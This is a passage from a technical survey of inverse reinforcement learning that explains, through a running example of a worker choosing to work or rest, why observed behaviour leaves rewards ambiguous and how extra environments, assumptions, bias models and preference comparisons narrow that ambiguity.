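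Some states never appear in the data. Suppose that working when tired could leave the worker exhausted, a third state. She rests when tired, so the observer never sees what she does when exhausted. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the data barely constrain the reward in such states. The observer could even assign a high reward to being exhausted, provided that the reward for the step into that state is low enough to explain why she never takes it.

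The least obvious source of ambiguity comes from a programming trick. People who train RL agents often add extra rewards for progress to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and the agent sometimes learns the wrong behaviour as a result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards of the wrong form. The right form starts from a potential Φ, which is an arbitrary number for each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions come to

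[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

All the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which no action can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adversarial IRL relies on the same cancellation. Ng and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP. Every choice of Φ therefore produces another reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

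### The worker changes jobs

Suppose the potential is 10 when the worker is tired and 0 when she is rested. Working when rested now earns 10 + 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 14.5, because half the time she ends the day tired. Working when tired earns 4 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 3, and resting when tired earns −10.

| State and action | Original reward | Reshaped reward | Original Q-value | Reshaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
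| Rested, work | 10 | 14.5 | 68.97 | 68.97 |
| Rested, rest | 0 | 0 | 62.07 | 62.07 |
| Tired, work | 4 | 3 | 59.86 | 49.86 |
| Tired, rest | 0 | −10 | 62.07 | 52.07 |

Both Q-values in the tired state fall by 10, so the gap between them is still 2.21. An optimal worker behaves identically under both sets of rewards, and so does a Boltzmann-rational one, including how often she makes mistakes. But under the first set she doesn't mind a day off, while under the second she hates days off when she is tired and takes them only to get back to work that she enjoys more.

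Suppose the job changes so that working when rested always tires her. Under the original rewards, a tired worker can expect 47.37 from alternating rest and work and 40 from working every day, so she still rests when tired. Under the reshaped rewards, held fixed at the numbers in the table, she can expect 16.05 from alternating and 30 from working every day. An agent that had inferred the reshaped rewards would therefore work every day, and no amount of data from the old job could have revealed the error.

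The reshaped rewards fail in the new job because they are held fixed when the odds of getting tired change. The 14.5 is an average of two outcomes, 19 if she ends the day tired and 10 if she doesn't. In the new job she always ends it tired, and the reshaped rewards would again lead her to rest if 19 replaced 14.5. But an observer who has inferred 14.5 from behaviour can't know that part of it depended on the old odds.

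Letting the reward depend on the next state creates a further problem. A reward of 60 for a working day that leaves her rested and −40 for one that leaves her tired also averages 10 in the old job, so it fits just as well as the original. With this reward, a rested worker in the new job would never work. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. They prove that if an action's transition probabilities in some state differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly gives that action that expected value in the new environment. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, this problem disappears but shaping remains.

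Both sets of rewards in the table still give the same prediction after some changes to the job. If the employer adds a bonus of 3 for working when tired and otherwise leaves the old job as it was, both predict that she will work every day, because adding the same bonus to both leaves them related by the same potential. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold even though the reward is ambiguous. This prediction depends on a demonstrator whose mistakes show how much she prefers one action to another. If she always acted optimally, the observer would learn only that tired work pays at most 6.2, and could not tell whether a bonus of 3 would be enough to make her work when tired.

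In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that people's decision rules change when government policy does, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Cao and colleagues cite it as the reason to look for the specific reward a person faces, rather than any reward that reproduces her past behaviour.

### The main theorems

Cao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains under different assumptions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) does the same. In the table, a maximum-entropy demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula with soft Q-values, and the observer knows the temperature σ.

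| Source | Demonstrator | Environment | What her behaviour fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Optimal, using every best action | One | Which actions are best in the states she visits |
| Skalse and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy | One | The reward, up to shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Cao and colleagues | Maximum-entropy | One | The reward, once the value of every state is known |
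| Kim and colleagues | Maximum-entropy | One, with a deadline, one starting state and no randomness | The total reward of every path, up to a constant |
| Cao and colleagues | Maximum-entropy | Two that differ enough | The reward, up to a constant |

For a single environment without a deadline, Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

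r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

is the only reward function for which a maximum-entropy demonstrator follows the observed policy π and the states have the values v(s). A count of unknowns explains the freedom to choose v. The worker's reward function consists of four numbers, but her policy supplies only two, how often she works when rested and how often when tired. Two numbers stay open, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. There too, behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping and changes to events that have no chance of occurring under the observed policy.

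Kim and colleagues complain that the all-zero example has misled people into thinking the reward is never identifiable. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with a constant reward would behave as randomly as possible, so more purposeful behaviour rules out a constant reward. They also show that when there is a deadline, rewards do not change over time and nothing happens by chance, behaviour fixes the total reward of every path up to a constant. The reward for each step can be worked out from these totals only if the possible paths are varied enough. Cao and colleagues, who extended the result to random transitions, give a simple sufficient condition for the case without randomness: the agent can stay in the starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps in all.

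The worker's new job meets this condition with a deadline of two days, because a rested worker can stay rested by resting or become tired in one day by working. On the last day, her choices depend only on that day's rewards. With σ = 1, the natural logarithm of her odds of working is then 10 if she is rested and 4 if she is tired. On the day before, it is 4.6 if she is rested, because work would leave her tired for the last day. An observer can tell from this drop of 5.4 how much worse it is to be tired than rested, which her behaviour without a deadline doesn't show. In practice, the observer would need an enormous amount of data, because log-odds of 10 mean that she takes only about one day off in 22,000.

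Randomness in the environment can make an agent's preference impossible to infer from its behaviour. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the next state is random whatever the agent does. One state may give 10 more reward than all the others, but no action makes it more likely, so the agent behaves as if every state gave the same reward.

A strict timetable can have a similar effect, as an argument by Cao and colleagues implies. Suppose an employee alternates between day and night shifts whatever she does. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to all her rewards by day and subtracting 10 from all her rewards at night doesn't affect her behaviour, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The observer can't find out which shift she prefers because she never gets to choose. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for identifying rewards that depend only on the state. Two states are linked if the agent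 can move to either of them from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Without randomness, one environment identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

### Observing several environments

If the worker rests when tired in the new job, the observer can rule out the reshaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same rewards are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing". Write P and γ for the first environment and P̃ and γ̃ for the second. The condition is that whenever two functions w and u satisfy

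w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)w(s′) = u(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a)u(s′) for every s and a,

at least one of them is constant.

The worker's two jobs pass this test. The equation for resting when rested gives w(rested) = u(rested), and the equation for working when tired gives w(tired) = u(tired). The equation for working when rested then holds only if w(rested) = w(tired), so w is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how a pair fails the test. One potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same reshaped reward, which then fits the behaviour in both. Two jobs with alternating shifts fail in this way, however much they differ otherwise.

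Comparing behaviour under two discount factors can also identify the rewards, but this usually requires a second person with the same rewards and a different degree of patience. In practice, the environments also have to differ substantially. If work tired the worker 51 per cent of the time in the second job, compared with 50 per cent in the first, the two jobs would pass the test in theory. But the same error in measuring her behaviour would distort the inferred difference between being rested and being tired about 50 times as much as if work always tired her in the second job.

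*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a reward generalises to new transition probabilities and constraints only if the data identify it up to a constant. This requirement seems unavoidable if the inferred reward has to work everywhere.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the learner choose the person's tasks. It assumes that she brings the same private reward to every task, such as a reward for courtesy to pedestrians whenever she drives. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking successfully. If the learner can set the added reward, it can repeatedly halve the range in which the private reward could lie. Suppose the reward for tired work is the only unknown in the worker's old job. She keeps working when the bonus is 3 and rests when it is 2. She switches when her own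 reward plus the bonus is 6.2, so her own reward for tired work must lie between 3.2 and 4.2. Another bonus can halve this range. The method works even when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal.

In the general algorithm, every state offers a choice between staying there and leaving for a reference state with a reward of zero. One demonstration therefore halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01. The method would be hard to use with people, because few would agree to live in a series of environments built to measure their values.

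Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner can't choose. For each task the agent proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps track of the region that contains the rewards still possible, acts on the reward at its centre, and cuts the region through the centre after each mistake. The number of mistakes is at most

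2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of unknown parameters in the reward. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. This is a worst case, but they prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d ln(1/ε). For a household robot a thousand mistakes might be tolerable, depending on what they are. The agent may never learn the full reward, since a long run of identical tasks has nothing new to teach it, but it doesn't need the full reward to repeat those tasks correctly.

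### Adding assumptions

An observer who sees behaviour in only one environment can assume part of the reward function. According to Rawat and Rust, one option is to treat the reward of one "anchor action" in each state as known, for instance zero for doing nothing. This supplies the one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined.

Suppose the observer knows that resting earns the worker nothing in either state, and that she is a maximum-entropy demonstrator with σ = 1. On rested days in the old job she takes a day off about once in 1,024. In this model the value of a state equals the Q-value of any action minus the logarithm of its probability, so

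V(rested) = 0.9 V(rested) − ln(1/1,024) = 0.9 V(rested) + 6.93,

and V(rested) is 69.3. The same step for the tired state gives 62.5, and the formula for r(s, a) then returns her true pay of 10 and 4. The answer depends heavily on a rare event, however. An observer who happened to see two such days off in 1,024 would put V(rested) at 62.4.

A wrong anchor is worse, because an observer can't detect it from the data. Suppose the reshaped rewards are the true ones, so that a day off when tired has a reward of −10. An observer who assumes a reward of 0 will infer pay of 10 and 4 and reproduce her behaviour in the old job perfectly. But the observer will predict that she rests on 63 per cent of tired days in the new job, when in fact she would rest on 6 per cent.

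Another option is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that can change over time, which adds a new set of free values at every step, and looks for the reward that changes least often. Its algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and then starting a new one. The paper proves that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in reasonable computing time. It also gives an approximate method for finding rewards that combine as few features as possible.

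These methods help if the person's rewards are stable or simple. But Shehab and colleagues also describe someone who moves from A to B, either because she likes B or because she dislikes A. The explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help to choose between them.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The observer can also learn the whole feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, instead of choosing one. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues with introducing this approach, which has become the most common framework in the theory of IRL. They also prove that when there are very many states, no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently without further assumptions, even if the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features.

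They propose instead to grade each reward's compatibility with the demonstrations by how close the demonstrator's return comes to the best possible return under that reward. Starting from rested, the worker's policy would fall short of the optimum by 0.8 if the reward for tired work were 6.3, and by 6.5 if it were 7. The feasible set excludes both numbers, but the grades show that 6.3 is nearly right. The amount of data needed to test rewards this way depends on the number of features, not the number of states, at least when the learner can explore the environment. Grading doesn't reduce the ambiguity, however, because a reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect grade.

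An agent acting in a new environment needs a way to choose among the remaining reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups, and the worker's new job shows how they differ. Suppose the observer knows only that the reward for working while tired is between −10 and 6.2. Resting when tired is the right choice if that reward is less than about 4.7.

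- "Best-case" methods pick any reward that fits. If they happen to pick 5, the agent works every day.
- "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest possible loss. Resting could cost a tired worker up to 14.7 and working every day up to 147, so the agent rests.
- "On-average" methods minimise the expected loss. If all the values are equally likely, the average is −1.9, and the agent rests.

The lower limit of −10 was arbitrary, and worst-case and average answers can both depend on such limits. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but they point out that the usual version, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen anything. They construct a set of rewards that gives each policy equal weight in the original environment, and they find a simple formula for the average of those that fit the observed behaviour.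 For an optimal demonstrator, the average reward is 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for every other action there. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, it is ln π(a | s). Rawat and Rust use the same reward as their example of one that fits perfectly but is not the true one.

In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agents tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the states she had visited, which is what the formula rewards. With no other information, this is defensible, and it works in the worker's new job, where she should still rest when tired. It fails in the job where days off seldom cure her tiredness, because an agent with the average reward would keep resting there, just as a clone would.

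## Inferring values from people who make mistakes

People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation. Premise 3 of the argument for learning values through IRL is that an observer can model these mistakes well enough. The observer needs some model of them because what a choice reveals about a person's values depends on how the person made it.

The worker rests when she is tired. If she plans optimally with a discount factor of 0.9, tired work can be worth at most 6.2 to her. For a discount factor of γ, with her other rewards unchanged, the limit is 20γ/(2 + γ):

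| Discount factor | Highest reward for tired work that fits her resting |
|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 |

A worker who thinks only about today wouldn't rest for tomorrow's sake, so if she rests when tired, the value she places on working tired must be zero or negative. If she worked on every tired day instead, the same numbers would be lower limits on that value. The observer sees her actions but not her discount factor, so the inferred value depends partly on an assumption about how she plans.

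### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including her skills and biases. Her behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward function, so the observer has to infer both. They assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy, so that a lack of data isn't an obstacle.

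These five pairs all produce the worker's policy:

| Planner | Rested: work | Rested: rest | Tired: work | Tired: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted sum | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimises the discounted sum | −10 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Maximises today's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimises today's reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ignores rewards and always follows her policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

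Every reward function is compatible with her behaviour under the last planner. The second row is the most troubling because a perfect minimiser of the negated reward does exactly what a perfect maximiser of the true reward does, but an assistant that maximised the negated reward for her would never let her work.

An assistant that doesn't know which of the first two rows is right has no safe policy. Suppose it has her work every day, starting from the rested state. Under her true rewards this earns 50.91, a loss of 18.06 compared with the best possible 68.97. Under the negated rewards it earns −50.91, a loss of 50.91 compared with the 0 she would earn by resting forever. The two losses add up to 68.97 whatever the assistant does, so one of them is always at least half that, or about 34.5. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for every policy there is some reward function under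 which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

Observing the worker in several environments can remove the ambiguity due to reward shaping, but it does not help here. The maximiser and the minimiser produce the same behaviour in every job she could take. The other planners in the table can also fit her behaviour in any number of jobs, if the state records which job she has.

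### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right split

Scientists faced with many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The strange pairs in the table look contrived, so one might expect this principle to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward, and argue as follows:

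1. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore needs only a little extra code to become a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.
3. Putting a minus sign before both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. Every pair therefore has an opposite of nearly the same length.

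A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out the last three pairs or distinguish a reward from its negative. A program's length depends on its language, so someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. They also show that the problem remains if the measure of simplicity includes running time.

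They also conjecture that any realistic split is much more complicated than the strange ones, because it would have to contain many details of human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This is plausible evidence but not a proof. The argument about minus signs doesn't need the conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't recover a person's values.

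### What an observer can add

The theorem rules out inferring values from behaviour alone, but observers rarely have only behaviour to go on. People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. The researchers call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely. One such assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, excludes the perfect minimiser but leaves many less extreme planners.

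Another option is to look for evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only four tens could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to please him by losing and think, given his confidence, that he probably does. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, her code might show which estimate she used and whether she was trying to win. For a human Alice, an observer would have to find the corresponding parts of her brain and know what they represent, which requires further assumptions.

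The choice of assumptions matters even more if the observer can influence the person. Suppose a company shows her a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. Her purchase record fits two interpretations. If an algorithm treats her as rational, it will infer that she likes the product and that the advertisement helped her get what she wanted. If it allows that the advertisement interfered with her planning, it can keep its earlier estimate of her preferences and count the purchase as a mistake.

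### Modelling known biases

Psychologists have documented many biases, and an observer can build them into the planner. In one of the best studied, people's preferences change as rewards get closer. Asked to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, people typically prefer to wait for the $110. After 30 days, some of them take the $100 instead of waiting one more day. An ordinary discount factor can't explain this switch, because it reduces a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting can explain it by dividing a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the person's impatience. With k = 1, the $100 and $110 are initially worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, but after 30 days they are worth 100 and 110/2 = 55.

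A simpler rule, counting everything after today at half its usual discounted value, has a similar effect on the worker. When she is tired, working today and resting tomorrow is worth 4 + ½ × 55.86 = 31.9, while resting today is worth ½ × 62.07 = 31.0. So she works today and intends to rest tomorrow, but tomorrow she faces the same choice and works again. An observer who assumes she plans optimally will conclude that working while tired is worth at least 6.2 to her. An observer who knows about her bias will conclude that it is worth at least 3.1, which is consistent with the true value of 4.

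Her behaviour also depends on whether she expects the bias to continue. If she realised that she would work on every later tired day, resting today would be worth 22.9 and working 22.0, so she would rest. Economists call people naive if they don't foresee their own changes of mind, and sophisticated if they do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time, so modelling anyone who discounts differently requires choices such as whether to treat them as naive or sophisticated.

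*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds both types of planner to Bayesian IRL. Its algorithm infers a person's preferences together with their beliefs, their impatience, how random their choices are and whether they are naive or sophisticated. In the main example, someone walks through a small town looking for lunch. A naive walker sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

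In one test, the walker went to a doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as random. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café. When they showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54 per cent said that she prefers the café. This only weakly supports the model, since 50 coin tosses would come up at least 54 per cent heads about a third of the time. But it suggests that many people don't assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

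Another of their experiments shows that the same walk can have several plausible explanations. When people knew nothing about the walker's earlier choices or what she knew, they often explained her route by a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or by a preference for a particular shop. They judged these explanations more likely than temptation, and the model also assigned them higher probabilities.

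A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, if the worker counted everything after today at 80 per cent of its usual value, she would rest when tired at a pay of 4 but work at a pay of 6, whereas an optimal worker would rest at both.

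Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

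### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour. They used a neural network designed to imitate value iteration as the planner, and assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The theorem shows that this isn't enough, so they tested two further assumptions. They gave one version of their algorithm the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. They gave the other no rewards, but first trained its planner to imitate an optimal agent, so that it began close to optimal.

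The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on 14 × 14 grids. Some were optimal and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or time-inconsistent, and each type had a version with Boltzmann-rational noise. The scores show how much reward an optimal planner obtained by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could have obtained:

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal | Learned, no such start |
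|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 2.6 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but only when the algorithm was given known rewards or a near-optimal start. Without either, the inferred rewards were almost useless, yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the walls of the grid moved, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, accurate predictions don't show that an algorithm has found the right values.

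The neural planner also introduced errors. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 per cent. They concluded that the neural planner's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, since the exact planner scored 96.1 per cent even for the naive one, but it scored only 8.7 per cent for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Better neural planners would reduce the imprecision. However, the experiment involved no human demonstrators, and people's biases may differ between tasks.

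### How much a wrong model distorts the reward

No model of a person will be exactly right, so premise 3 depends on whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many more. If the observer only needs a reward that gives the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any demonstrator who tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The maximum-entropy model falls between the two.

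If all the rewards are unknown, assuming the wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. Doubling the temperature, for example, just doubles every inferred reward. In the earlier example, doubling it changed the worker's inferred pay for tired work from 4.0 to 1.8 because the observer held her other rewards fixed.

None of the standard models tolerates an incorrect discount factor or incorrect transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that, however small the error in either, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions will be below 0.5. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, 0.5 means that they are more or less unrelated, and 1 means that they rank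 the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate had at first presumed that a small error would do little damage.

Reward shaping explains why. An observer who believes the worker's discount factor is 0.9 treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If her discount factor is actually 0.91, only a difference of 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would be harmless, so the observer makes an error of 0.01Φ(s′). With a potential of −1,000 for being tired and 0 for being rested, this error adds a bonus of 10 for every day she ends tired. An agent that maximised this reward with the correct discount factor would have her work every day.

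The observer also has to measure behaviour accurately. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational worker with a temperature of 1 cares very little about her job, so her rewards are all a thousandth of their usual size. She works on 50.2 per cent of rested days, and would work on 49.8 per cent if her rewards had the opposite sign. A measurement error of half a percentage point could therefore reverse the observer's conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead the observer to infer a reward function that ranks policies in almost the opposite order to the true one.

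These are worst cases, and a potential of −1,000 would be an odd inference for someone who earns 10 a day. If only the reward for tired work is unknown, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 raises that reward's upper limit only from 6.21 to 6.25. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the restricted set still includes the true reward.

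Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify conditions under which a better model of the person always leads to a more accurate reward, and report that for several simulated biases, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward function, which real data seldom provide. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, because two reward functions with tiny values can differ very little and still rank every policy in opposite orders. The objections are sound, but they don't show that large errors are common. A slightly wrong model is probably tolerable if the observer knows a lot about the possible rewards, but there is no guarantee of this for an observer who knows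 nothing about them.

### Attitudes to risk

Some choices look like mistakes only because the model leaves out something about the person. Standard IRL assumes that people care about the average return and not about how much returns vary. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of someone choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they have already earned €1,000.

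In their model, the person maximises the average of a utility function U applied to the total reward. Suppose the gamble pays out half the time and U is the square root. With nothing earned so far, the certain €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12. With €1,000 already earned, the utilities are 32.40 and 32.77, so the person chooses the gamble. If the recorded state doesn't include past earnings, the same person appears to make different choices in the same state, and an ordinary IRL algorithm has to treat some of them as errors.

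When the utility is separate from the reward, the reward describes what the person is trying to achieve and the utility describes how she feels about risk. But the observer must then infer both. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward is known and infer only the utility. Even then, many utility functions usually fit the person's behavior, and some of them give wrong predictions when the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the person in several environments narrows the range, as it does for rewards.

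### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because she is new to a task, like the worker who never tried resting when tired. An observer who assumed she was an expert would conclude that working while tired was worth at least 6.2 to her.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from someone who eventually learns. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. If she faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can predict that her latest action is the best one. The total loss from acting on these predictions is at most 1 more than her own. With several states, the observer does the same in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

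However, the full reward function cannot be recovered. Suppose a viewer tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers. Her later choices will be the same whether she finds comedies almost as good or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks to zero.

A learner who approaches Boltzmann-rational choice reveals more about her values, because she keeps choosing inferior options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. If the viewer ends up watching three thrillers for every comedy, at a temperature of 1 a thriller is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more to her than a comedy. The observer can estimate such differences from how often she has chosen each option, and her early mistakes matter less as the record grows. The observer must know her temperature, however,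 and the method would fail for the worker who never tried resting.

### Information missing from the record

A good decision can look like a mistake if the observer has less information than the person who made it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data set doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised the inferred reward would give everyone B, including the patients who need A.

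Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the doctors are experts, and ask how much information must be missing for their decisions to look optimal. Their algorithm first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and adds an adjustment for each patient, as small as possible while still explaining the doctors' choices. In tests that included simulated cancer treatment, the adjustments were larger when more information was missing, and they tended to separate patients whose hidden circumstances differed.

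The method can't recover the missing information or prove that any is missing. If some doctors did make mistakes, the method would use adjustments to explain those too. Large adjustments are a reason to collect better records before training a system on the data. Deciding whether to trust the doctors or the records requires evidence from outside the data set, such as whether the doctors measured blood pressure before they chose.

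## Learning values from comparisons and from interaction

Premise 4 of the argument for learning values through IRL is that a system acting on the inferred reward function serves the person. Even if that function explained nearly everything she had done, a system maximising it would also try things she had never done, and the function might be badly wrong about those. Developers therefore seldom rely on demonstrations alone. They ask people to compare the system's outputs, or let the system keep learning from a person while it helps her.

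### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a trained network that predicts a reward, and developers usually fit it to people's comparisons of outputs. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Raising A's reward to 5 increases this to 98 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

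This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, but an observer can use it to learn things that behaviour leaves open. If an optimal worker rests when tired, the observer learns only that tired work is worth at most 6.2 to her. The observer could instead ask her to compare a tired day at work with a day off. If she judges each day by itself, the rewards are 4 and 0, and she chooses the day at work 98 per cent of the time.

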